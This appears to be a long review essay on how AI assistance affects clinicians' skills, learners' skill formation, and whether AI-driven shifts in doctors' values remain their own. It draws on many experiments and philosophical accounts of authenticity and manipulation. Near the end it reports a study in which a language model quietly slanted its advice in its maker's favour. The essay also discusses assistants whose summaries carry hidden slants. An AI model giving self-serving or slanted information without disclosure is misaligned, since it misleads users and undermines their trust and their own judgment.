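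Besides regular unaided practice, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that suspending the AI for a time may pay off later. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and to track performance with and without AI separately. In the bowel clinic, a routine built on these proposals might look like this:

1. Before installing the tool, the clinic records how often each doctor finds adenomas, what kinds, and how long they take to withdraw the camera.
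2. After installation, it switches the tool off for some sessions. It picks these at random, so that doctors can't save the tool for difficult patients.
3. Once or twice a year, each doctor takes a test on recorded video, with and without the tool's advice.
4. Doctors see their own results, which may restore confidence that they have lost for no good reason.
5. If a doctor's unaided results fall, the clinic suspends the tool for her for a few weeks, gives her practice with feedback, and tests her again.

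Aviation is the usual model for maintaining skills, because pilots have to refresh theirs every year. But the Polish researchers, in their reply to the letters, cite aviation as a field where too much automation has weakened manual skills. So a yearly refresher may not be enough if pilots rarely fly by hand in between.

Nobody has shown that such a routine prevents deskilling by AI. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The Japanese study comes closest to testing regular unaided work, but it had no comparison group of doctors who always used the tool. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment that tested a remedy on people using a chat assistant, not on experts at work. Feedback about how they were using the assistant led people to hand over less of their thinking to it, and when they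 later worked alone, they scored about as well as people who had never had it.

The routine also has a drawback for patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with a tool and 36.7 percent without one. Suppose the clinic does 200 colonoscopies every three months and turns the tool off for a fifth of them. If the tool helps as much as it did in those trials, doctors will miss adenomas in about three patients each quarter that they would have found with it. We don't know how many cancers would result, because the trials didn't establish the effect on later cancer, and many observational studies have found no benefit from the tools. Practising on recorded video avoids these extra misses.

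### Why one clinic may not notice a loss

A clinic that tracks unaided detection could easily miss a fall as large as the Polish one. Call the detection rate *p*₁ before the tool and *p*₂ after it. The number of unaided examinations needed in each period is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two *z* values set how often the clinic is willing to be wrong. A value of 1.96 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance, known as the power, of detecting a fall of this size. For a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent,

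$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.284 \times 0.716 + 0.224 \times 0.776\,]}{0.06^2} \approx 820$$

The same formula, turned round, gives the chance of detecting the fall with fewer examinations.

| Unaided examinations in each period | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11% |
| 200 | 28% |
| 400 | 50% |
| 820 | 80% |

Each Polish centre did about 200 unaided examinations in the three months before the tool arrived. A clinic of that size would need about a year of records from before the installation to reach 820 examinations. If it then switched the tool off for a fifth of examinations, it would get 40 unaided ones a quarter and need about five years to collect another 820. A single doctor could not realistically collect enough, since the Polish doctors averaged only about 42 examinations each in those three months.

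Clinics can work around this by pooling their results. If four clinics of that size all left the tool off for three months, they would together do about 800 unaided examinations, though they couldn't tell from the pooled figure which clinic or doctor had got worse.

The Japanese team used a running tally called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In a simple version, the clinic scores each examination 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if she doesn't, subtracts her old detection rate, and adds the result to the total. The total stays near zero if she is as good as before, and drops by about 6 for every 100 examinations after a fall like the Polish one. Chance alone typically moves it by 4 or 5 over 100 examinations, so the clinic would still need several hundred to be fairly sure that her detection rate had fallen. But it can check the tally at any time instead of waiting for a fixed date.

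Recorded video is much more efficient than real examinations, because the clinic can choose clips that it knows contain polyps. In real examinations, most of the variation comes from whether the patient has an adenoma at all. In the Polish study, the detection rate fell by about a fifth. If a doctor who once spotted the polyp in 90 percent of test clips declined by the same proportion, she would spot it in 71 percent. By the formula above, about 65 clips in each of two tests would give 80 percent power to detect that drop. But clips test whether she recognises a polyp on the screen, not how thoroughly she moves the camera to look behind folds. She may also try harder in a test than in routine work, so the clinic could miss the kind of inattention that Budzyń and colleagues suspect.

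The video test can also separate the two kinds of deskilling if the doctor judges each clip alone before seeing the tool's advice. Suppose she still gets 70 of 100 clips right by herself, as she did a year ago. On the 12 clips where she was right and the tool was wrong, she used to keep her own answer 9 times and now keeps it only 4 times. Her own judgment is as accurate as before, but she trusts it less. Twelve clips are too few to rule out chance, so the clinic would need to include more cases that the tool gets wrong.

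## Letting learners build skill while using AI

The clinic's trainee has never looked for polyps without the tool, so she has no earlier unaided score to compare with later ones. With the tool on, she may find almost as many polyps as her experienced colleague, but that doesn't show whether she could find them alone or would notice one the tool missed.

### Doing well and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, the lasting change that carries over to new conditions. Practice that feels harder often produces more learning, because people build a skill by recalling a method, noticing a mistake and correcting it. Help that takes over those steps can improve performance while reducing learning.

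*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) also separates the help a system is set to give from the thinking the learner does. A designer controls only the help. One student may click through a hint-giving tutor until the hints add up to the answer, while another solves the problem first and uses a plain chatbot to check it. Researchers likewise can randomly assign the kind of help people get, but not whether they think.

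### Experiments in which learners did worse alone

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students help from GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Some classes used a plain chatbot, and others used a version that gave hints but withheld the answer. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the hints. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without it.

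The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes an experiment at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, which covered four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they immediately took an exam on very similar problems. On a scale of 100, exam scores averaged about 32 for students who had practised with only books and notes, 27 for those who had used the plain chatbot and 32 for those who had used the version that gave hints. Hints more than doubled practice scores but didn't raise exam scores. The exam result for the hint version is also consistent with a loss of up to about 3 points, so it doesn't prove that hints are harmless.

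Adults learning a skill for work can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that the 52 developers, most of them junior, had 35 minutes for the task and took a quiz a few minutes later. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill a developer needs to catch an AI's mistakes.

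In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three experiments of 10 to 15 minutes each. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with an AI assistant that already had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

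In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of these problems, and those who hadn't solved 74 percent. But Liu and colleagues had excluded people who did badly during practice, and some weak participants could have stayed in because AI gave them the answers. The second experiment screened people beforehand with a test they took without AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points, with AI users at 71 percent and the others at 77. In the reading experiment, AI users scored 76 percent and the others 89.

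People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the first experiment, they skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for people who had not. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8 percent, compared with 1 percent. The difference in the second experiment, 10 percent compared with 7, could be due to chance. Nobody lost money for skipping or answering incorrectly, so people with more at stake might have persisted longer.

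All of these tests came within minutes of using the AI. The longest delay before a test in the experiments Fan reviews is 45 days, in Barcaui's study of 120 students. On that surprise test, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

### Experiments in which learners gained

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with a similar tool. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI they liked, and about 70 percent of that half used one.

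On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3 percent. This gain of 0.28 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. But more of the students who had been allowed AI broke the rules during this test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. A week later, nobody broke the rules, and the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. If AI had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

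In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), learners wrote their own replies, and AI coaching came only between conversations. In three four-minute text chats, 968 adults tried to comfort an AI character with a problem such as a lost job. Some received personal feedback from an AI coach between chats. They improved more than people who practised without feedback, by about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations on each of six behaviours, such as asking questions and holding back unwanted advice. Of those with the coach, 22 percent clearly improved, compared with 3 percent of those without feedback.

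Repetition alone therefore taught people very little. But a language model did the main scoring, and the later chats took place in the same session with the same kind of AI character. Nobody tested whether participants became better at comforting a friend, or whether they still had the skill a month later.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that in the fraction and programming experiments, the AI could perform the exact step that the test later required. In the essay experiment, the AI could write the essay, but the test was about the essay's subject. Students with AI in that experiment spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, which probably helped them on the test.

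Contractor and Reyes set the same time limit for everyone, and students with and without AI studied for equally long. Outside a laboratory, people using AI may finish sooner. The study shows that students can learn more from half an hour of study with AI, but not whether they will study for that long when no one has set the time.

Learners also used the AI in different ways, and their results differed accordingly.

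| Later unaided result | Had the AI do the work | Asked for hints or explanations | No AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming quiz | 33% (12 people) | 69% (12 people) | 67% |
| Fraction problems, second experiment | 65% (189 people) | 76% (82 people) | 77% |
| Topic test after a week, compared with no AI | 0.24 standard deviations lower | 0.24 standard deviations higher | – |

The pattern is consistent, although the estimate for essay-writers who delegated is based on fewer than ten students. But in the programming and fraction experiments, people who asked for explanations did only about as well as people without AI.

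People chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that asking for answers caused the losses. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, 37 people had the assistant but reported never using it, and they solved 89 percent of the final problems. People who had no assistant solved 77 percent. Neither group had used AI, so the difference probably reflects what kind of person turns help down. Patience or interest in mathematics could likewise explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores on three easy problems beforehand, but such a short, easy test is a poor measure of patience.

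Experiments that randomly assign some learners to be steered avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six in which everyone had the same AI tool but some learners were pushed to do more of the thinking. In four, later test scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, a tutor with built-in support did no better than ordinary ChatGPT, and written guidance reduced copying but did not raise exam scores. So design seems to affect learning, though some designs that look sensible do not work.

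Even with random assignment, it can be unclear why a design works. In Bastani and colleagues' study, the version that gave hints also had correct solutions supplied by teachers, while the plain chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time. The plain chatbot's wrong answers might therefore have caused the harm, but lost practice is the better explanation. Students did not do noticeably worse on exam problems matching those on which the chatbot's reasoning tended to be wrong, and Liu and colleagues also found losses when the AI had every answer right.

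In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change how much help people took by varying how many points they had to spend on it. The 124 participants worked out the order of six objects from five clues. For 20 minutes, some could reveal the position of one object by spending a small number of points, set at either a lower or a higher level. Everyone then solved puzzles alone.

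| Help available during practice | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 6.7 | 1.32 |

This order is what one would expect if help displaces practice, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help was significant only by a lenient statistical standard. All three groups were equally accurate in the end, though the group that had cheap help was slower. People who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, but this too was their own choice, so the extra thinking may not have caused the improvement.

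The effect of AI on learning may also depend on what the learner already knows. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues that gave some patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Senior lawyers can judge a draft and learn from it, but junior lawyers may be unable to tell which parts are worth copying.

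### Designing the help

Showing the AI's answer only after a trainee has made her own attempt suits practice sessions, where no patient depends on her first answer. In the clinic, she would mark suspicious spots on a recorded video and then see the boxes drawn by the tool.

It is less clear whether learners need to be required to make their own attempt first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose exercises for others with AI advice. In one version, the AI predicted the choice a person would probably make and explained why its own was better. In another, people had to choose first, and the explanation addressed their actual choice. Both groups learned about equally well, but those who had to choose first felt less competent and less autonomous. In *AI Tutoring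 Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 students who had a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor they could use freely, or a textbook with a tutor they could use only after reading on their own. The main reason for making students wait was the worry that tutoring would replace reading, and it did not.

Hints let a stuck learner continue without handing the whole problem to the AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, mathematics help written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent with no help. Bastani and colleagues found no gain from hints over books and notes, so a buyer should ask what the hints were compared with. The designer also has to stop learners from clicking through to the answer,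 perhaps by requiring a new attempt after each hint.

The content of an explanation also affects learning. Buçinca and colleagues found that people built more skill when the AI explained why its choice was better than the one they were likely to make than when it only gave reasons for its choice. Their decisions with AI were no less accurate. A standard explanation for the trainee might list everything that makes a spot look like a polyp. A contrastive one could read, "This looks like a fold because it is flat, but the blood vessels stop at its edge." The experiment measured only short-term learning. To use this approach, a developer would need to know which mistakes trainees usually make.

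Feedback should give a beginner something to act on. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received AI feedback on their work. Some feedback told them what to change, some only prompted them to reflect, and some did both. The odds that students revised their work were nearly three times higher with directive feedback than with reflective prompts alone, and the mixture did best. Students can revise without learning, so the trial doesn't show which of them could later do better unaided. But a trainee who can't yet recognise a flat polyp would get more from "Look again at the lower left. How does that fold differ from the one beside it?" than from "Are you sure?" Reflective questions meant to protect people's values can be hard to act on for similar reasons.

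The feedback also has to be correct. If the polyp tool grades the trainee's answers, she will learn to repeat its mistakes, including overlooking any kind of polyp it tends to miss. Recorded videos with laboratory results are a better standard for grading her.

Finally, the help should decrease as the learner improves. None of these experiments withdrew help step by step, so the best pace is unknown. One method, building on Wu and colleagues' prices, is to charge a little more for each hint as the learner progresses. The clinic could start the trainee on recorded videos with feedback after each one, then have her examine patients with the tool off while a senior doctor watches. The clinic would switch the tool on only once she had reached a set standard without it.

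An exam without AI can give learners a reason to practise. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming site and looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first try. Among most users, those with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly. Among users who had entered contests that ban AI, there was no clear link. Yao interprets this as the contests' qualifying rounds screening out people who let AI do their practice. Knowing that a qualifying round is coming may also change how people practise, but these records aren't enough to separate the two effects.

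### An acceptance test for a training tool

The test should be supervised and measure what learners can do alone on new cases. Scores achieved with the tool and learners' own opinions are both poor substitutes. In the puzzle experiment, people who had used AI did worse alone afterwards than their assisted scores predicted. In Bastani and colleagues' study, students who used the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. In Contractor and Reyes' study, students without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, but the real gain after a week was 3.9.

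Supervising tests of learners' skill matters because learners may otherwise use AI to answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with problems it can't. After ChatGPT's release, students' later results on the AI-solvable problems fell relative to the others on supervised tests, but rose on unsupervised ones, where the odds of a correct answer increased by 85 percent. A vendor that relied on unsupervised online tests could therefore mistake cheating for learning.

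The clinic should test trainees before they start, at the end of training and again at least several weeks later. The gain in the essay experiment shrank from 7.2 to 3.9 points within a week. Chance could account for some of the drop, but a same-day test may well overstate a tool's benefit.

Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises without AI and one that gets no extra practice. For example, a vendor could run such a trial with trainees and test them on new video clips a month later.

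| Practice | Correct with the tool on | Correct without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 84% | 68% |
| Without the tool | 84% | 74% |
| No extra practice | 80% | 60% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise an 8-point gain in unaided skill, even though ordinary practice would have given 14 points. The trainees who practised with the tool haven't lost any skill, but they have learned less than they could have. The trial should also record how long each group practised. If the tool lets trainees finish in half the time, a hospital may accept the smaller gain or have them spend the time saved on more cases.

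In the framework, competence includes knowing when one may be wrong, so correct answers alone are not enough to show it. Trainees should also state how sure they are of each answer, to show whether they are more confident when they are right. Some clips should show the tool's boxes in the wrong place, to test whether trainees reject them.

Such a trial needs many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

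$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

learners. That is 98 for a difference of 0.4, 392 for 0.2 and 1,568 for 0.1. Fan advises planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, because everyday use varies more than use in an experiment. A test at the start reduces the numbers. If starting scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, about half as many learners will do. A trial with 20 trainees that finds "no significant harm" has shown almost nothing.

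No clinic has hundreds of trainees, so the evidence has to come from the vendor or from hospitals working together. The clinic can still give each trainee the supervised test and use her results to decide when to reduce the AI's help.

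## Judging whether a change of values is the person's own

A clinic can check a trainee's polyp findings against laboratory results, but it has no comparable way to check what its doctors care about. One doctor, for example, seems to give survival more weight after a year of reading the chat assistant's summaries. She never decided to change, but she now recommends surgery more often to patients like the 81-year-old man.

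Her values may not have changed. If the assistant's summaries taught her that older patients recover from bowel surgery better than she thought, she could recommend it more often while caring about the same things. That would be a change of belief, which she can check against published figures. Her values have changed only if she would now choose differently even with her old beliefs about the outcomes. The discussion below assumes that they have.

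### Acting against values one still holds

AI advice can conflict with a person's values without changing them. Karlan examines this problem in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, using the philosopher David Brink's idea that an authentic act follows the ideals a person sincerely accepts at the time.

Karlan's main example is Hallie, a hiring manager with more than 250 applications for a junior job. She wants to hire someone qualified and is committed to treating every applicant fairly. A software filter narrows the pile to 15, she picks six to interview, and the person she hires does well. But such filters can worsen human bias, so this one may have dropped equally good applicants because of something like a name. If it did, Hallie broke her own commitment without knowing it.

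In one variation, Hallie asks how the filter works and the company tells her it's a business secret. In another, a human assistant sorts the applications. Hallie notices a pattern, asks about it, hears that the assistant wants the "right kind of people", and rejects the list. She could discover the conflict by questioning the assistant but not by questioning the filter. Karlan also imagines a Hallie who doesn't care about fairness and is happy with the biased list. Her decision is authentic but has no other merit, so authenticity doesn't guarantee a good decision.

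A harder case involves Dahlia, a doctor who has an unconscious patient and can't reach the family. She consults a hypothetical program that predicts patients' preferences, and it predicts that this patient would want aggressive treatment. Dahlia provides it, but the patient wakes up and says she would rather not have had it. Karlan counts Dahlia's decision as inauthentic because it went against her commitment to respecting patients' wishes, even though she couldn't have known the prediction was wrong.

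This seems too strict. Dahlia did act on her commitment, using the best evidence she had, but that evidence was wrong. Karlan points out that she would reasonably feel regret, but people also regret accidents that don't involve being untrue to themselves. Hallie's case is more convincing because the filter treated applicants unfairly, even though the hire turned out well.

In her first week with the assistant, the clinic's doctor could be in Hallie's position. Suppose a summary covers survival in detail but includes only a vague line about living with a bag. She still cares about comfort as much as she did before, and she would object if a colleague pointed out the slant. A year later, she might read the same summary and see nothing wrong with it. Her recommendation now matches her values, so the inauthenticity Karlan describes is gone, but only because her values have moved towards the assistant's.

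Buijsman and colleagues build on Karlan's work and examine how people come to hold their values. They consider failures in this process more serious. Taking away the assistant may stop the doctor from acting against her values, but it won't bring back values she has lost, and she may not want them back.

### Endorsing a value and learning where it came from

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are for things people want, from second-order desires, which are about what they want to want. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) illustrates this with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and truly wants to be a painter.

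Frankfurt would ask whether the doctor wants to be moved by length of life as much as she now is. The priority is hers if she endorses it wholeheartedly, whatever caused it, but not if she keeps steering patients towards surgery and wishes she didn't. But a year with the assistant may also have changed what she wants to want, which is a problem for this test.

Gerald Dworkin also based autonomy on people's ability to reflect on their desires and accept or change them. Buijsman and colleagues group both philosophers under "static" accounts, which look at how a person's motives and values relate to each other at one time. That is a little unfair to Dworkin, who also required "procedural independence", meaning that manipulation or similar influences have not subverted the person's reflection. Dworkin would therefore want to know how the assistant influenced the person over the year. But it is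 difficult to say which influences subvert reflection and which improve it.

John Christman's test for whether a value is a person's own centers on how she came to hold it. Roughly, the value is hers if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on that history, with a correct understanding of it and nothing distorting her reflection. Alienation is stronger than mild regret, since she would have to feel that she could not go on holding the value as part of a life story she accepts.

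Suppose someone tells the doctor that the assistant put survival first in nearly every summary, and that this is probably why survival came to matter more to her. She might be glad, because she thinks she used to give up on older patients too soon. Or she might be appalled that the order of items on a screen had changed what she tells seriously ill people. Christman would accept the new priority as hers in the first case but not the second. The clinic can find out how she reacts by telling her, so an assessor doesn't have to guess.

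Her reaction could mislead, though. A doctor who despises chatbots might feel alienated from a good idea only because it came from one, while an easy-going colleague might not mind real interference. Christman's requirement of undistorted reflection is meant to exclude such prejudices, but an assessor would have to decide what counts as a prejudice.

Christine Korsgaard's idea of practical identity helps explain what the doctor would judge the value against. A practical identity is a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living, such as being someone's mother or a member of a profession. These identities give people reasons to act and rule some actions out. A habit of pressing for surgery fits badly if the doctor sees herself above all as someone who helps patients live as they choose, but it fits well if she sees herself as someone who fights disease.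 Many doctors see themselves both ways, so the idea can help her decide what to consider but doesn't settle whether the value is her own.

### Values a person is trying to acquire

All of this works best when the person already has a settled point of view. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people trying to acquire values they don't yet have. A student who finds classical music dull may take a course because she suspects she is missing something. She can't fully explain why the music is worth loving, because that is what she hopes to learn. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning they anticipate a value she only partly grasps.

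The student's present values can't be the final standard for judging the change, because she is trying to improve them. The doctor might likewise have suspected that she undervalued the time old people have left, and set out to learn from the assistant's summaries and from talking to patients who had chosen surgery. By the end of the year she might have come to value extra time in a way she couldn't have defended at the start, and the change would still be her own.

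But in the case as first described, she wasn't trying to learn anything of the kind. Callard's account then gives no reason to credit her with the change. It gives no reason to condemn the change either, since people also come to love places and other people without setting out to. Aspiration also doesn't protect anyone from a bad teacher. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) responds to this worry, that advisors meant to support people's aspirations could manipulate them.

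Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy largely by how far people determine the change themselves. The doctor who set out to learn about old age largely determined her own change, because she chose the direction and could have stopped, while the doctor who drifted had hardly any part in determining the change.

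The duty not to prevent legitimate changes creates a problem for adaptation, one of the remedies that Buijsman and colleagues propose. An assistant that learned the doctor's old priorities and wrote every summary to suit them would prevent the drift, but it might also keep her from discovering that she gave up on older patients too soon. Buijsman and colleagues want to leave room for changes that a person's core identity supports, but a system can't easily tell in advance which changes those will be.

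### The awareness condition

Buijsman and colleagues don't choose between theories of authenticity. They propose one basic condition: the person must be "in principle able to become aware" of the shift. Their argument, with an unstated premise filled in, goes like this:

1. A new value is a person's own only if she can judge whether it fits her practical identity.
2. She can judge this only if she is in principle able to become aware that her values have shifted.
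3. Repeated use of an AI system can shift people's values in ways they don't notice.
4. If such shifts build up, people may come to hold values that are not their own.

A person must be aware of a shift in her values for the new value to be her own, but awareness is not enough, since she may notice the shift and reject it.

There is a gap between steps 2 and 3, because the experiments that Buijsman and colleagues cite tested what people noticed, while the condition concerns what they could have noticed. In one experiment, most participants missed the slant of an AI writing assistant. But anyone who would have understood a one-sentence explanation from the researchers could, at least in principle, have become aware of it. So the experiments don't show that anyone failed the condition. Requiring people to have noticed would close the gap, but hardly anyone keeps track of their values closely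 enough to meet that requirement.

Step 1 is also open to dispute. The doctor's new priority might fit her identity perfectly, and she might welcome it if she knew. Christman could accept the value as hers even if she had no way of finding out. Buijsman and colleagues could reply that she is merely lucky. They argue the same way about missing failure signals, which they count as a loss even when the tool makes no mistakes. Both arguments depend on the view that self-government is partly an ability to check, and anyone who doesn't share that view has little reason to accept step 1.

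### Upbringing and the meaning of "in principle"

The condition may demand too much, because people absorb many of their values without noticing. A child who grows up in a hospitable family comes to value hospitality before she can ask whether it suits her. Killmister leaves the origins of values out of her theory for this reason.

One answer is that children don't yet have a practical identity for a new value to fit or conflict with, so the condition could apply only to adults. But adults also change without noticing. A young surgeon who trains where all the senior staff favour operating will probably come to favour it too, and few people would conclude that her priorities aren't her own. Brown goes further and argues that people come to know themselves largely through other people's advice. A mother who asks her son how he would feel about breaking bad news to cancer patients several times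 a month may help him find out what he wants.

AI influence may differ in kind from human influence. *AI and My Values* (2026) argues that people have evolved to detect the motives behind human influence, such as status or affection, but can't sense the objectives that training gives an AI system. Only 35 percent of the study's participants believed an AI could have values, and someone who thinks a system has none may not look for a slant.

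The contrast is weaker than it sounds. The young surgeon's seniors had no motive for her to detect, since they were just doing their jobs. One doctor will struggle to notice an assistant's slant, but a clinic can measure it far more easily than a senior colleague's. The clinic can give the assistant descriptions of 500 invented patients and count how often its summaries favour surgery. Buijsman and colleagues point out that researchers can often identify a system's values through such correlations, without new techniques for explaining AI.

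The condition accepts the influence of upbringing and professional training largely because of the phrase "in principle". An adult can usually look back and work out where she got her love of hospitality. But if the phrase covers anything that is possible at all, the condition excludes almost nothing, since a team of researchers with ten years of recorded consultations could make almost any doctor aware of almost any shift. If it means that a person could notice the shift by thinking about it this evening, the young surgeon fails the condition.

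A workable limit in between is that the doctor should be able to discover the shift by means she already has, with reasonable effort, and early enough to do something about it. She might reread the letters she wrote to patients last year, ask a colleague who has known her for years, or look at the clinic's own test of the assistant.

With this limit, whether a doctor meets the condition depends partly on where she works. Two doctors could undergo the same shift in values, and only the one whose hospital keeps old letters and tests its assistant would be able to detect it. Abilities often depend on equipment, as the ability to know one's own blood pressure depends on having a cuff, so authenticity can reasonably depend on record keeping. The limit also gives the clinic a role, because it can supply the records and test results even though it can't inspect anyone's values directly.

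### Judging a shift with values that have already shifted

The condition may also be too weak. The doctor could notice that she now puts more weight on survival, compare this with her idea of herself, and approve only because the assistant has changed that idea too. Buijsman and colleagues recognise this difficulty when they ask how anyone could tell authentic values from manipulated ones after large-scale manipulation.

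An AI system could plausibly change a person's self-image. Leuenberger explains in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people form their self-image partly from how others respond to them. An AI companion is usually agreeable and has only the information its user chooses to give it, so it can reinforce self-deception that a friend might correct. The clinic's assistant is not a companion, but if it regularly praised the doctor as someone who fights for her patients, she might start to judge herself by that description. Such a change can also be welcome. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people found AI-rewritten accounts of themselves closer to who they wanted to be but further from who they were.

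Sharma and colleagues look in conversations for shifts in value judgments that the user doesn't endorse or that conflict with the user's authentic values, and they note that some shifts are appropriate. A shift the user regrets is fairly easy to recognise. If she approves of the shift, it could still conflict with her authentic values, but the conversation may contain no trace of what she valued before.

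The doctor has some protection because the shift is limited to one domain. The assistant has not influenced how she cares for her own father, what she believes about death, or which of her old teachers she admires, so she can test the new priority against all of these. If she would never press her father to have the operation, she has reason to wonder why she presses her patients. She would have less protection if she also asked the assistant about her father.

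The doctor could also compare her present view with something she wrote before she started using the assistant. The old statement would be evidence that her view has changed, but it wouldn't show which view is better or automatically outrank the new one. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) raises a similar question about people with dementia, whose carers may have to choose between what the person used to value and what she wants now. Carers don't normally consult former values when they decide what is best for someone, and the doctor, unlike a person with advanced dementia, is able to reconsider.

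Christman would have the person reflect on the change under varied conditions, perhaps after a few weeks without the assistant or with a colleague who disagrees. Someone whose whole outlook had changed could still pass all of these checks. An assessor could detect this only by deciding what the person ought to value and comparing their actual values with that. The assessor would then be judging whether the values are correct, which is a different question from whether they are the person's own.

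### Manipulation and influence that nobody intended

Manipulation is the most familiar way of giving people values that aren't theirs. In 2019, Daniel Susser and colleagues defined it as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decision-making. Michael Klenk proposed a weaker requirement, carelessness, which means that the manipulator wants an effect and doesn't care whether the method helps people see their reasons, even if there is no wish to deceive anyone.

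In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that definitions of manipulation based on intention don't suit algorithms. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, since no single employee may have foreseen the outcome, let alone intended it. The claim that an algorithm has intentions is even more controversial. Graff also considers a proposal by Pepp and colleagues, who count an influence as manipulation only if its tendency to produce its effect helps explain why the influence occurs. This definition avoids the problem of intention, but people usually can't explain a neural network's output well enough to apply it.

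Graff proposes dropping the question of whether an influence is manipulation. On this view, an influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could refrain, which makes the wrong a kind of negligence. Graff writes about social media, but the idea transfers easily to decision support. The table applies these views to four possible reasons the clinic's assistant might stress survival.

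| Reason for the slant | Hidden intent | Carelessness | Predictable, avoidable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maker of surgical instruments secretly paid for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer tuned the summaries to please doctors and never checked whether they gave a fair picture | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer should have foreseen the effect |
| The training texts report survival more often than comfort, and careful tests missed the slant | No | No | Probably not |
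| As above, but the developer now knows and leaves it in place | Only if it hides the slant on purpose | Yes | Yes |

The third row is quite realistic. Even if everyone involved means well, a summary built around figures will tend to favour survival over comfort, because only survival comes in months and percentages. Other kinds of hidden slant already occur. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' own values influence the information they give, without users being told. When an investor asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if she was considering Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if she was considering OpenAI. This distorts a belief, so the immediate danger is that the investor acts against her existing values.

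Karlan compares two cases that differ only in whether someone intended to influence a person's choice. Georgia, a philosophy student, searches the web for articles on whether to switch to law. In one case, a group of law schools has secretly paid the search company to favour articles that recommend law. In the other, nobody has paid, and the algorithm happens to show her the same articles. Karlan counts the paid case as inauthentic because Georgia wanted a representative range of views, but hesitates to say the same of an ordinary web search.

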